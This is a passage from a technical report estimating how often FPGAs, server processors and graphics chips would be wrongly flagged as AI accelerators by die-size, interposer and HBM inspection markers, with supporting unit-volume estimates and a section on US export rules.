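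Splitting also allows an FPGA to be larger than a single exposure can print. *Reliability evaluation of an extreme TSV interposer and interconnects* (Banijamali, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes a 20 nm FPGA with three slices of 23 by 14 mm. Together the slices cover 966 mm², more than the reticle limit, though each is only 322 mm². The interposer, at 25 by 45 mm, was also too large for one exposure. The engineers either stitched two exposures together or placed two smaller interposers side by side, connected by the slices on top. The chip is probably the VU440, which TSMC's *Industry 1st N20 FPGA on CoWoS* names as the first 20 nm FPGA in that kind of package.

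### The largest current parts

Three later FPGAs extend the design. AMD sells two, and the third comes from Altera, which Intel owned when the chip appeared in 2019.

| FPGA | Process | Main dies | Transistors | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtex UltraScale+ VU19P (2019) | 16 nm | four | 35 billion | CoWoS |
| Stratix 10 GX 10M (2019) | 14 nm | two | 43.3 billion | EMIB |
| Versal Premium VP1902 (2023) | 7 nm | four | 70 billion or more (estimate) | silicon interposer |

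Xilinx launched the VU19P with nine million logic cells (Xilinx, 2019). AnandTech's *Xilinx Announces World Largest FPGA Virtex Ultrascale VU19P with 9m Cells* names its process and packaging. Tom's Hardware's *Xilinx Introduces World's Largest FPGA With 35 Billion Transistors* gives what it calls a very rough estimate of 900 mm² for the four dies together, or 225 mm² each. A die would have to be 2.7 times that estimated size to count as large. Octopart's component catalogue page *AMD XCVU19P-2FSVA3824E* still lists the seven-year-old part as in production.

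Intel had already used EMIB to attach memory and input-output dies to an FPGA. The GX 10M was its first FPGA to join two dies of programmable logic this way, according to New Electronics' *Intel sampling Stratix 10 FPGAs*. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Launches Stratix 10 GX 10M; 10M LEs, Two Massive Interconnected Dies* reports three silicon bridges between the two dies and a package of 70 by 74 mm. AnandTech's *Intel’s EMIB Now Between Two High TDP Die* reports four more bridges to the transceivers, the circuits for fast external links. Intel evidently overcame two difficulties that had made Wu, a Xilinx engineer, doubt in 2015 that EMIB would suit FPGAs as well as CoWoS: silicon and the organic substrate expand differently when heated, and the two sizes of bump are hard to align.

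The GX 10M is the FPGA here most likely to trigger the die-size marker. Each of its two dies has about 21.7 billion transistors. Tom's Hardware gives figures for two chips on similar processes, an Intel AI chip with 28 billion transistors on 688 mm² and Nvidia's V100 with 21 billion on more than 800 mm². At those densities, a GX 10M die would be roughly 530 to 840 mm².

AMD (2023) advertises the VP1902 as having twice the capacity of the previous generation. If each logic cell takes as many transistors as in the VU19P, the chip would have about 70 billion, and each of its four dies would be about 270 mm² at the A100's density. The true figures are probably higher because Versal chips also have fixed circuits for processors, memory control and an internal data network, as Gaide, Gaitonde and colleagues (2019) explain in *Xilinx Adaptive Compute Acceleration Platform*. The dies are probably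 still not large, since bringing all four to 600 mm² would take almost 160 billion transistors at that density, but the margin is uncertain. The same paper describes a new use for the interposer, which now carries long wires between distant parts of a single die as well as between dies. These wires are about 30% faster than the die's own wiring.

None of the three FPGAs uses a leading-edge process, meaning the 5 nm class or newer. A filter that excluded older processes would remove all three, and with them most of the false positives that large FPGAs cause, but it would also remove the A100, a 7 nm accelerator. Setting the limit at 7 nm would keep the A100 and the VP1902 and drop the other two FPGAs. An inspector at the packaging plant can't see which process was used, so they would need records from the fab that made each die.

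The VP1902 remains at the top of AMD's range, above the newer Versal Premium Gen 2 chips. Halfacree's *AMD Targets High-Bandwidth, High-Performance Workloads with Its Versal Premium Gen. 2 FPGA* lists the newer chips at 1.4 to 3.3 million logic cells, so the largest has about a third of the VU19P's capacity.

### FPGAs that carry HBM

Some FPGAs have HBM in the package, which makes them the hardest to tell from an accelerator by eye. Altera's Stratix 10 MX connects its memory through EMIB. AMD's Versal HBM series uses an interposer, and AMD's *100% Material Declaration Data Sheet for Versal HBM XCVH1782-LSVA4737* (2024) lists the interposer die and its micro-bumps among the components. Chip makers publish documents like this to show what substances their products contain. An inspector could use them to learn about a package without an x-ray, as long as the maker is honest.

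According to Xilinx's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022), the HBM series is for compute-intensive work that memory speed would otherwise limit, such as buffering and filtering network traffic or searching large data sets. The series has at most 32 GB of HBM, so a memory capacity threshold above that would exclude it, along with most router chips.

An FPGA is harder to classify than a router because its owner can load a circuit that runs a neural network after the chip leaves the factory. Some Versal chips also include an array of processors for uses that, according to Gaide and colleagues, include machine learning and wireless signals. An FPGA is still a false positive under the definition used here, since its maker did not build it mainly for AI. Anyone assembling a secret training cluster is unlikely to use FPGAs, because the programmable wiring wastes a lot of silicon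 and the large parts are expensive.

HBM may also become rarer in this market. *AMD launches Versal Premium Gen 2 with on-package memory* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AMD's new parts for defence, test equipment and professional video have up to 32 GB of LPDDR5X in the package. LPDDR5X is the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, and it does not need an interposer.

### Who buys the largest FPGAs, and how many

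The main customers for the largest parts are other chip designers. A mistake in a finished chip is expensive to fix, so they first load the design onto a bank of FPGAs that behaves like the future chip, only slower. Engineers call this emulation or prototyping, depending on the set-up. AnandTech gives speeds of 50 to 300 MHz, which is fast enough to boot an operating system and find faults in hardware and software months before the first silicon arrives.

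Capacity matters most here because each extra FPGA adds a boundary that signals must cross. Rob Bauer, a product manager at AMD, says in DistyParts' *AMD's largest adaptive SoC boasts a range of improvements* that capacity matters more to this market than to any other. Intel claimed that one GX 10M could replace four of its older FPGAs and use 40% less power. The Chinese verification company Newtouch built successive platforms on the 2000T, the VU440 and the VU19P, according to an AMD case study.

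Neither AMD nor Altera publishes unit sales, so they have to be estimated from revenue. In 2024 AMD reported about $3.6 billion for its embedded segment, which contains the former Xilinx business and some processors, and Intel reported about $1.5 billion for Altera. Most of that $5.1 billion came from smaller chips. Prices are just as uncertain. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article quotes a distributor's price of about $63,700 for the VU13P, a smaller relative of the VU19P, but the same discussion mentions complete evaluation boards with such chips for around $10,000. Large customers surely pay much less than the distributor's price.

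If emulation-class parts bring in 5 to 15% of the revenue and sell for $10,000 to $30,000 each, AMD and Altera sell between 8,000 and 75,000 a year, and 25,000 is a reasonable middle figure. The size of one emulation job suggests that this is plausible. Xilinx equated the 2000T's two million cells with 20 million logic gates, so a VP1902, with some 18 million cells, can emulate about 180 million gates. At four transistors per gate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would make 20 billion gates, enough to fill about 110 VP1902s. 25,000 FPGAs would be enough for a few hundred jobs of that size. An actual job could need fewer FPGAs, because much of the H100 is memory, which takes less room to emulate, and designers often emulate only part of a chip.

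The interposer marker would also flag many FPGAs below the top of the product range. If all multi-die FPGAs make up 20 to 40% of the two companies' revenue and sell for an average of $4,000 to $10,000, the companies sell 100,000 to 500,000 a year, with 200,000 as a working figure. The shares and prices are assumptions, so the true number could lie outside this range. It is very unlikely to exceed 1.3 million, because at $4,000 a chip that many would account for the companies' entire revenue.

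Large FPGAs use little packaging capacity. About 50 interposers of 1,000 mm² fit on a wafer, so 200,000 FPGAs a year would use 4,000 interposer wafers, or somewhat fewer if Altera's EMIB parts are a large share. A million accelerators with 2,500 mm² interposers would use about 67,000 wafers.

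## Server processors

A server processor, or central processing unit (CPU), runs the ordinary software of a data centre, such as websites, databases and the programs that feed data to AI accelerators. It has dozens or hundreds of cores, each of which can run a separate program. Companies buy tens of millions of these chips a year. A marker for AI accelerators that flagged 1% of them would produce more false positives than one that flagged every multi-die FPGA.

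For years, designers put all of a server processor's cores on one die, until the reticle limit stopped them. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) describes how this happened at Intel. Intel's 2017 server processor had 28 cores in a grid, and one more row or column would have made the die too big to print. A denser process later raised the maximum to 40 cores, but the next design added a matrix-multiplication unit to every core. A single die would then have held only 34 cores, so Intel had to use several dies.

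AMD has mostly built its processors from many small dies on an ordinary substrate, while Intel joins a few large dies with silicon bridges. Nvidia keeps all the cores on one very large die and, in its newest processor, moves the other circuits to small dies around it.

### AMD's EPYC

AMD's EPYC processors have had the same basic layout since 2019. Small compute dies, which contain the cores, surround a central input-output (I/O) die that connects them to memory and the rest of the server. Until this year, signals between the dies ran through an ordinary package substrate. AMD uses one compute die design for much of the range, because it can make a cheaper model by fitting fewer compute dies. Small dies also have a high yield, which helps AMD move to a new process early.

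The largest model of Turin, the 2024 generation, has 192 cores on 12 compute dies. Mujtaba's *AMD EPYC Venice “Zen 6C” CPU Die Size Analyzed* puts each compute die at about 85 mm² on TSMC's 3 nm process and the I/O die at about 426 mm² on the 6 nm process. A wafer would hold about 760 of the compute dies, which makes it easy to distinguish from a wafer of H100s. The package contains more than 1,400 mm² of silicon, but it has neither a reticle-sized die nor 2.5D packaging.

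Venice, the 2026 generation, has a different package, with up to 256 cores on eight compute dies and two separate I/O dies. Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) measured the silicon when AMD showed it without a lid in January, at about 165 mm² for each 2 nm compute die and 353 mm² for each I/O die. Mujtaba estimates more than 375 mm² for the I/O dies. None of the dies is close to 600 mm², so the processor still doesn't meet the die-size marker.

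AMD's EPYC Venice almost certainly uses 2.5D packaging. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Venice 2026 with 1.3x Thread Density and 1.7x Performance* reported in 2025 that AMD expected it to. Chips and Cheese saw that the links between dies no longer ran through the organic substrate, and Wong and Patel describe the new packaging as AMD's equivalent of EMIB. AMD probably made the change because so much data has to cross between dies. AMD (2026) lists Venice's memory bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes per second, 2.6 times Turin's, and all of that data passes through the I/O dies.

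It is less certain which packaging technique Venice uses. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* names CoWoS-L and a TSMC method for stacking dies. AMD mentioned both techniques in its May announcement of Venice's production ramp, but only in reference to its wider range of AI and data-centre products. If TrendForce is right, Venice competes with accelerators for the same packaging lines. An interposer under all ten main dies would also have to cover at least 2,000 mm², not much less than the 2,500 mm² assumed earlier for an accelerator.

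Die size is also a poor way to recognize AMD's newest accelerators. The MI455X, which AMD sells in the same racks as Venice, also has 2 nm compute dies, which Chips and Cheese estimated at 140 to 160 mm² each. An inspector looking at AMD's 2 nm wafers would therefore see dies of similar size for processors and accelerators. The inspector could identify the accelerator by die size only from its two base dies, which lie under the compute dies and measure about 747 mm² each. TSMC makes the base dies on its 3 nm process.

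In July, AMD listed Venice as in production, with server makers' systems due from the fourth quarter. According to XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*, a smaller version will follow in the first half of 2027. Verano, a related processor for AI racks, is due in the second half of that year. AMD has not disclosed whether Verano will have one die or several, so it could be an EPYC with a large die.

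### Intel's Xeon

Intel began joining server dies with EMIB silicon bridges in Sapphire Rapids, which reached the market in 2023. It has four dies with 15 cores each and nearly 1,600 mm² of silicon, or about 400 mm² per die. The grid of cores continues across the bridges, so the processor behaves much like a single large die.

Emerald Rapids, released later that year, has two dies with 33 cores each. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the grid crosses between dies seven times, compared with 20 in Sapphire Rapids, so the links take up less area. Intel kept the same process and core design. If the total silicon area also stayed near 1,600 mm², each die is about 800 mm², almost the same size as the H100's. Both markers would flag this chip, but a filter for leading-edge processes would remove it, because Intel makes it on an older 10 nm-class process.

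That filter does not help with Xeon 6, the 2024 generation. Its performance models have up to three compute tiles and two I/O tiles ("tile" is Intel's word for a die in such a package). The Next Platform's *Intel Rounds Out “Granite Rapids” Xeon 6 With A Slew Of Chips* compares the compute tiles' process, Intel 3, with TSMC's 3 nm. Intel's Hot Chips 2023 slides list EMIB and separate compute and I/O dies as common to the whole generation. Chips and Cheese's *A Look into Intel Xeon 6’s Memory Subsystem* describes how signals pass between neighbouring tiles through the embedded bridges. The interposer marker would therefore flag every Xeon 6 built this way, including cheap models with few cores.

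Whether a Xeon 6 tile counts as a large die depends on the model. The tile in the biggest model has 44 cores and an estimated area of 598 mm², but an outside estimate can easily be off by more than the 2 mm² that separates it from the 600 mm² threshold. Wong and Patel also list a 50-core tile, which Intel uses alone in mid-range models. That tile probably exceeds the threshold. If area grows in proportion to the number of cores, it has about 680 mm². Some circuits do not grow with the core count, which would make it smaller, but it also has eight memory channels, compared with four on the 44-core tile.

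A threshold of 700 mm² would probably exclude both tiles and still flag the H100's 814 mm² die. It would not exclude Emerald Rapids.

Clearwater Forest, which Intel launched this year as Xeon 6+, adds 3D stacking. Twelve small 24-core dies sit on base dies that contain the cache (fast memory for frequently used data) and the connections between cores. Copper pads on the two layers bond directly, without solder bumps. Intel makes the upper dies on its newest process, 18A, and the base dies on Intel 3. An inspector at the fab would see small dies on the 18A wafers, but the area of the base dies is not public. Intel reuses the I/O tiles from Xeon 6 and probably uses bridges again, so the interposer marker should still flag the package. Wong and Patel expected Intel to keep production low because the bonding step had poor yields.

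Intel's next main processor, Diamond Rapids, moves away from bridges just as AMD adopts advanced packaging. *Intel Diamond Rapids Packs 256 Cores, 16 Core Chiplets* (Leong, 2026) describes 16 compute dies stacked on four base tiles, with ordinary substrate wiring between those tiles and two central I/O dies. Each base tile acts as an interposer for the four compute dies side by side on top of it, but it also contains 320 MB of cache. An inspector would need a rule on whether a base tile with its own circuits counts as an interposer. XPU.pub expects the processor in 2027.

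### Nvidia's Grace and Vera

Nvidia designed its server processors mainly to work beside its own accelerators. The first, Grace, is a single die with 76 cores, of which up to 72 are active. The accelerator can use Grace's memory over a fast link. That memory is up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, which needs no interposer, so the interposer marker does not flag Grace.

Grace's die area does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the die-size marker would flag it. Nvidia pairs one Grace with every two Blackwell accelerators, and each Blackwell has two large dies. If Grace's die is also large, one in every five large dies in these racks is a Grace processor. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) expected Blackwell to outsell its successor, Rubin, this year, so Grace is still a high-volume product.

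Vera, the processor for the Rubin generation, has both a reticle-sized die and 2.5D packaging. Wong and Patel report six dies in a CoWoS-R package: one reticle-sized 3 nm die with all the cores, four that connect to memory, and one that handles other input and output. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* also counts six working dies in a photograph, plus two blank spacers, but notes that Nvidia has not confirmed the number. The article suggests that Nvidia can save money by making the smaller dies on an older process, but Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC makes all of Vera's silicon on 3 nm.

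Nvidia keeps the cores on one die so that each has equally fast access to memory and to the other cores. In an EPYC or a large Xeon, a request that crosses to another die takes longer. A single large die has a lower yield, so Nvidia prints 91 cores and uses at most 88 to recover some of the loss.

Vera would look rather like an accelerator on a packaging line, with one huge die and smaller ones along its edges. The smaller dies are not HBM stacks, because Vera's memory, up to 1.5 terabytes, sits on separate modules outside the package. Checking for HBM would therefore distinguish Vera from Rubin. Without that check, an inspector who counted every 2.5D package for these racks as an accelerator would overcount by half, since each Vera serves two Rubins. Subtracting a fixed share would not correct the count exactly, because Nvidia decided in March to sell Vera on its own as well, according to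 TrendForce.

| Processor | Largest die | Process of that die | Packaging | Die-size marker | Interposer marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC Turin | about 426 mm² (I/O) | 6 nm | ordinary substrate | no flag | no flag |
| EPYC Venice | about 353 to 375 mm² (I/O) | 6 nm | 2.5D, possibly CoWoS-L | no flag | flag |
| Xeon 6, 44-core tiles | about 598 mm² | Intel 3 | EMIB | borderline | flag |
| Grace | not public | 5 nm class | ordinary substrate | unknown | no flag |
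| Vera | near 858 mm² | 3 nm | CoWoS-R | flag | flag |

Large cloud companies also design processors for their own data centres, and their layouts vary. Amazon's Graviton3 has a central 5 nm compute die and six smaller dies, joined by EMIB. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 has two 3 nm compute dies. Google's first Axion has a single large 5 nm die, whose area Wong and Patel do not give. Arm has designed a processor for Meta with two dies, each half the reticle size (about 430 mm²) and well below the threshold. Processors have used interposers since at least 2019, when Huawei's Kunpeng 920 became the first built on CoWoS-S.

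### Processors with HBM for scientific computing

A few server processors carry HBM. Weather models and many other scientific simulations perform only a few calculations on each number they fetch from memory, so memory speed limits them more than arithmetic does. HBM speeds them up even when the cores stay the same.

Intel's Xeon Max is a version of Sapphire Rapids with HBM in the package. TechInsights' *Intel SRMJF (formerly Sapphire Rapids) Xeon CPU Max 9462 Processor* lists one model with 32 cores and up to 64 GB. Fujitsu's A64FX, a 7 nm chip for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has 32 GB on a CoWoS interposer. Microsoft's HBv5 servers each contain four custom AMD processors with more than 100 GB of usable HBM per chip. The AMD chip appears to be a version of the MI300 accelerator with processor dies in place of graphics dies.

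These chips are the hardest false positives to rule out because the checks that work for other processors fail for them. HBM distinguishes Rubin from Vera, but the Xeon Max also has HBM. With the matrix-multiplication units that Intel added to Sapphire Rapids, it has both of the features that Scher and colleagues use to recognise an AI chip, although the amount and speed of each differ greatly from those of an AI accelerator. Wong and Patel estimate that processors without dedicated matrix hardware are 100 to 1,000 times worse than graphics processors at AI calculations, and say that Intel's matrix units did not change the processor's supporting role.

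A minimum memory capacity of 70 GB would exclude the Xeon Max and the A64FX and still include the 80 GB H100, but it would miss the early A100s, which have 40 GB. It would not exclude the AMD processor in HBv5, which has more memory than the H100.

Visual inspection would not distinguish the HBv5 chip from the accelerator, because both have the same general arrangement of base dies, interposer and memory stacks. They differ in the dies on top, which can be hard to tell apart. Chips and Cheese could not see the boundaries between the compute dies when they examined the newer MI400 package without its lid. An inspector would need assembly records, a detailed x-ray image or a working sample to test.

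Few of these processors exist. Fugaku has 158,976 A64FX chips, and Aurora, a US supercomputer, has 21,248 Xeon Max chips. Microsoft has not published the number in HBv5. Including smaller machines, a reasonable guess is that 200,000 to 300,000 of all three types have been made, most of them for Fugaku by 2021. New production is probably below 50,000 a year. If 10 million accelerators were made a year, counting these processors as accelerators would cause an error of at most 0.5%, and there would be few enough of them for inspectors to check individually.

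### How many server processors ship each year

Intel alone shipped more than 100 million Xeon Scalable processors in the five years before November 2022, or about 20 million a year, according to Wong and Patel. Neither Intel nor AMD publishes current yearly unit sales, so a newer figure has to be estimated from revenue. In its July presentation, AMD valued the data-centre processor market at about $26 billion in 2025. List prices range from a few hundred dollars to almost $20,000, but large buyers get discounts and most units are not the top models. At an assumed average of $900 to $1,300, $26 billion would buy 20 to 29 million processors.

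Demand has risen since then. A working estimate for 2026 is 30 million processors, with a plausible range of 20 to 40 million. AMD expects the market to reach about $220 billion in 2030. Part of that revenue growth will come from higher prices and chips with more cores, so shipments will not rise eightfold.

Only some of these processors trigger a marker, but the number is still large. AMD says it has 46% of server-processor revenue. Its share of units is probably lower, and Nvidia and the cloud companies sell or use their own chips, so this estimate assumes that Intel ships half the total, or 15 million. If 30 to 60% of these have EMIB, the interposer marker would flag 4.5 to 9 million Xeons. Using a working figure of 6 million, and with 10 million accelerators in the same count, Xeons alone would make up more than a third of the flags. A check for HBM would remove nearly all of these Xeons.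 AMD's Venice will add more flagged packages as it replaces Turin, which adds none.

AI is a growing reason to buy these chips. An AI agent (a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps) runs code, searches the web and queries databases, and most of that work happens on ordinary processors. Training also uses them, for example to run and check the code a model writes. Wong and Patel cite a Microsoft site built for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building of processors and storage supports a 295-megawatt cluster of accelerators.

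In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said AI agents were causing a "resurgence in the role of CPUs" in AI data centres. He said this demand adds to the demand for accelerators, and that almost all processor designers are TSMC customers. Asked how the growth divides between processors and accelerators, Wei gave no numbers but said TSMC was allocating wafers to balance the two, which use the same leading-edge processes.

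An inspector therefore can't assume that a fab's AI business consists only of accelerators. Greater use of AI agents could increase production of Vera and Venice processors on the same lines, and their share of output could change each quarter. Vera, like switch chips built for AI clusters, could be classed as either AI or non-AI, so the wafer estimate needs both a strict and a wide count of non-AI chips.

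## Graphics processors and high-end desktop chips

A graphics processor (GPU) calculates the colour of every pixel on a screen many times a second. Most pixels can be calculated independently, so adding copies of the same arithmetic block makes the chip faster, and the fastest models have grown almost as large as a single exposure allows. AI accelerators were developed from GPUs, which gamers still buy in large numbers. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, puts 2025 shipments of graphics boards for PCs at 44.8 million. Most have small dies, but if only 3% had a large one, that would be more than a million large dies a year, probably more than for any other product outside data centres.

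### Nvidia's AD102 and GB202

Nvidia designs the graphics chips on about nine in ten of these boards, though other companies build most of the boards themselves. It gives each die a code name and uses it in several card models, often with some of the arithmetic blocks switched off. NVIDIA publishes the areas of its gaming dies, which it does not do for its switch chips:

| Die | Top gaming card | Area | Process | Transistors | Memory |
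|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA102 (2020) | RTX 3090 | 628.4 mm² | Samsung 8 nm | 28.3 billion | 24 GB GDDR6X |
| AD102 (2022) | RTX 4090 | 608.5 mm² | TSMC 4N | 76.3 billion | 24 GB GDDR6X |
| GB202 (2025) | RTX 5090 | 750 mm² | TSMC 4N | 92.2 billion | 32 GB GDDR7 |

All three are large dies, though AD102 exceeds the 600 mm² threshold by only 8.5 mm². Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* gives slightly higher areas measured from photographs, 616 mm² for AD102 and about 762 mm² for GB202.

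A filter for leading-edge processes would remove GA102 but not the other two. HWCooling's *Blackwell* explains that 4N is a version of TSMC's 5 nm process and Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell chips use a further refinement called 4NP. Fab records could therefore distinguish GB202 from those accelerators, but not from the H100, which also uses 4N.

Raising the die-size threshold does not help much either. A threshold of 780 mm² would exclude the GB202 gaming die and keep the H100, but it would also miss AMD's MI455X accelerator, whose largest dies, at about 747 mm², are smaller than GB202.

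GB202 has no successor on sale. Peddie notes that no product launches stimulated demand in the third quarter of 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, reports a leaker's claim that the next generation is still more than a year away. TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* extends the claim to AMD. Neither report is based on a company announcement.

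### Memory on the circuit board

The interposer marker does not flag AD102 or GB202, because each is a single die on an ordinary package substrate, with its memory in separate packages on the circuit board. This graphics memory (GDDR) has far fewer data lines than HBM, but each runs much faster. GB202 has 512 data lines, and on the RTX 5090 each carries 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes per second (512 × 28 / 8). The H100 reaches about 3,350 gigabytes per second with several HBM stacks, at a much higher price.

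Graphics companies could switch from GDDR to HBM. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a gaming card from 2015, had a 596 mm² die and four HBM stacks on a silicon interposer. It would have met the interposer marker but fallen 4 mm² short of the die-size marker. AMD later went back to GDDR for its gaming cards. Accelerator makers now compete for HBM and interposers, so a return to that design looks unlikely.

### One die for games and AI

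Nvidia also sells GB202 in professional cards. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* compares the RTX 5090, which has 170 of the die's 192 processing blocks enabled, with the RTX PRO 6000, which has 188. The professional card has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the RTX 5090, so it can hold AI models that do not fit on the gaming card. Nvidia sells it in workstation and server versions.

Earlier dies had the same mix of uses. The Next Platform lists AD102 as the chip in Nvidia's L40 data-centre accelerator and GA102 as the chip in the A40. All these dies have matrix-multiply units, which games use to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Scher and colleagues rely on two features to recognise an AI chip, matrix hardware and HBM, and the GB202 has only the matrix hardware.

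Neither an inspector nor the fab can tell from a GB202 wafer what its dies will be used for, because Nvidia assigns each die to a product after testing shows how many of its blocks work. Test records could reveal each die's grade, but the first visible difference appears on the circuit board assembly lines. GB202 has sixteen memory connections. The gaming card has one 2 GB memory chip on each, and the professional card has two 3 GB chips on each, half of them on the back of the board. An inspector on an assembly line could tell the cards apart by counting memory chips, but these lines belong to many companies and are far from the fab.

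A card sold for gaming may later be used for AI. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers forbids use in data centres, but there is no technical barrier to it. Workshops in China have moved AD102 dies from RTX 4090 cards onto new boards with 48 GB of memory, making cards that are useful in AI servers.

Misclassifying these cards would do limited damage because the links between them are slow. A GB202 card exchanges data with others over PCI Express, the standard connection inside a PC, at about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 900 for a data-centre Blackwell. If the training of a very large model were split across thousands of gaming cards, they would spend much of the time waiting for data, so a hidden stock of them would be more useful for running models or training small ones.

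The estimates here count GB202 dies on gaming and workstation cards as non-AI chips and those on server cards as AI accelerators. A stricter count of non-AI chips would include only the gaming cards, since many people buy workstation cards for AI.

### What US export rules have said about gaming cards

US export controls issued by the Commerce Department in October 2023 cover only part of this product range. The rule scores each chip by multiplying its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, whatever market it was designed for. Below 4,800, the controls cover only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and they also consider those chips' scores divided by die area.

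By NVIDIA's figures, the RTX 4090 performs 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 5,285. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700, and both cards are above the rule's limit. The RTX 5080, with a smaller die of 378 mm², scores about 3,600 and is exempt as a gaming card. Its score per square millimetre is 9.5, well above the 5.92 at which the rule restricts data-centre chips of that class, so the same chip would need a licence if NVIDIA marketed it for data centres.

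The rule also let exporters send gaming cards above the limit to China after notifying the government. Nvidia responded mainly by making slower versions. TweakTown's *Check out these beautiful die shots of NVIDIA's new Blackwell GB202 GPU* shows that the China-exclusive RTX 5090D contains the same GB202 die. Nvidia advertised 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second for it, which includes the speedup from skipping zeros. The rule excludes that speedup, which halves the figure and gives a score of 4,750, just under the limit.

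These thresholds apply to finished products. An RTX 5090 and a 5090D can come from the same wafer, and the difference that determines their legal status arises only after the wafer leaves the fab.

### Desktop chips made of several dies

AMD's top gaming cards of 2022 use 2.5D packaging but have no large die, the reverse of Nvidia's. The Radeon RX 7900 XTX has a 5 nm graphics die of about 300 mm² and six 6 nm dies of about 37 mm² each, which hold cache and connect to GDDR6 on the circuit board. Layers of fine wiring in an organic material join the seven dies. This counts as 2.5D packaging, so the interposer marker would flag the card even though it has no HBM. AMD then returned to single dies. The die in the newer RX 9070 is 356.5 mm² according to Chips and Cheese, and neither marker flags it.

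Apple's Ultra chips, used in its most powerful desktop computers, each join two high-end laptop dies. The M1 Ultra (2022) connects two M1 Max dies through a silicon interposer with more than 10,000 signal lines, which carry 2.5 terabytes per second. The operating system treats the pair as one chip. The M2 Ultra and M3 Ultra use the same method, so the interposer marker flags all three.

Apple's M1 Max and M3 Max dies are probably too small to meet the die-size marker. The M1 Max has 57 billion transistors on about 430 mm². The M3 Max has 92 billion on a 3 nm process, and if that process fits 30% more transistors into the same area than the M1 Max's does, the die is about 530 mm².

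Apple's chips can also run large AI models. The M3 Ultra launched with up to 512 GB of memory, more than six times the H100's, and Apple advertised it for language models with over 600 billion parameters. Its in-package memory is LPDDR5, so a check for HBM would exclude the chip.

Apple sells roughly 25 million Macs a year. If 0.5 to 2% of them have an Ultra chip, that is 125,000 to 500,000 Ultra chips a year. The M5 Pro and M5 Max laptop chips, which Apple introduced in 2026, also combine two dies. If the connection between the dies is dense enough to count as 2.5D packaging, the number of false positives from Apple would rise into the millions.

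Ordinary PC processors may be a much larger problem for the interposer marker. Intel's Core Ultra 200S desktop processors have several small dies side by side on a silicon base that contains only wiring, which is an interposer under the definition used here. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives total desktop processor shipments of 14 million, and his third-quarter report gives 17.4 million, which together suggest about 60 million a year. If a tenth of these had such a base, the marker would flag 6 million a year. Intel also builds many of its laptop processors this way. A check for HBM would exclude all of these processors. AMD's Threadripper workstation processors, like EPYC Turin, use small dies on an ordinary substrate, so neither marker flags them.

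| Chip | Largest processor die | Memory | Packaging | Die-size marker | Interposer marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB202 | 750 mm² | GDDR7 on the board | ordinary substrate | flag | no flag |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX | about 300 mm² | GDDR6 on the board | organic interposer | no flag | flag |
| AMD RX 9070 | 356.5 mm² | GDDR6 on the board | ordinary substrate | no flag | no flag |
| Apple M3 Ultra | about 530 mm² (estimate) | LPDDR5 in the package | silicon bridge | probably no flag | flag |
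| Intel Core Ultra 200S | well below 600 mm² | separate modules | silicon interposer | no flag | flag |

### How many large graphics dies ship each year

Peddie's figures imply shipments of about 11.4 million graphics boards in the first quarter of 2026, 12.5 million in the second and 11.2 million in the third. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 46 million. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* puts Nvidia's share of the market at 90% in the second quarter. If that share held all year, about 42 million of the boards would use Nvidia chips.

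Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so the best public source for the split between large and small dies is the monthly hardware survey by Steam (2026), the online game shop run by the US company Valve. In September, 18.2% of surveyed computers had a desktop card from Nvidia's current RTX 50 series, and 0.38% had an RTX 5090, the only model in the series with a large die. The RTX 5090 therefore made up 2.1% of these cards, down from 3.2% in August. The drop probably reflects a change in who answered the survey, because the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by more than seven percentage points over the same period.

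Assuming new sales divide among models in the same proportions as the cards in the Steam survey, Nvidia sells 0.9 to 1.3 million RTX 5090s a year. The true number is probably higher, because people who buy the card for AI may never install Steam. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 5090 is more popular among Steam users* also notes that the survey groups rarer models under "Other", which may include the RTX 5090D.

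Revenue provides a rough check on the number of RTX 5090 cards. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, reports 12.0 million boards worth $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an average of about $730. If an RTX 5090 sold for $2,500 and all other boards averaged $700, the RTX 5090 would make up about 2% of boards. If the others averaged $600, it would make up 7%. Those shares of 46 million boards come to 0.8 to 3.2 million cards. A reasonable working figure is 1.5 million, with a range of 0.8 to 3 million.

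Workstation cards add a smaller number of GB202 dies. Nvidia's professional graphics business had revenue of about $1.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, before the Blackwell models went on sale, and has grown since. If workstation cards with GB202 now bring in $1 to $3 billion a year at an average of $7,000 each, Nvidia sells 140,000 to 430,000 of them a year. A middle value of 250,000 brings the total to about 1.75 million non-AI GB202 dies a year, more than three times the working estimate for large switch chips. In a year with 10 million AI accelerators of two large dies each, these GB202 dies would be about 8% of the combined total.

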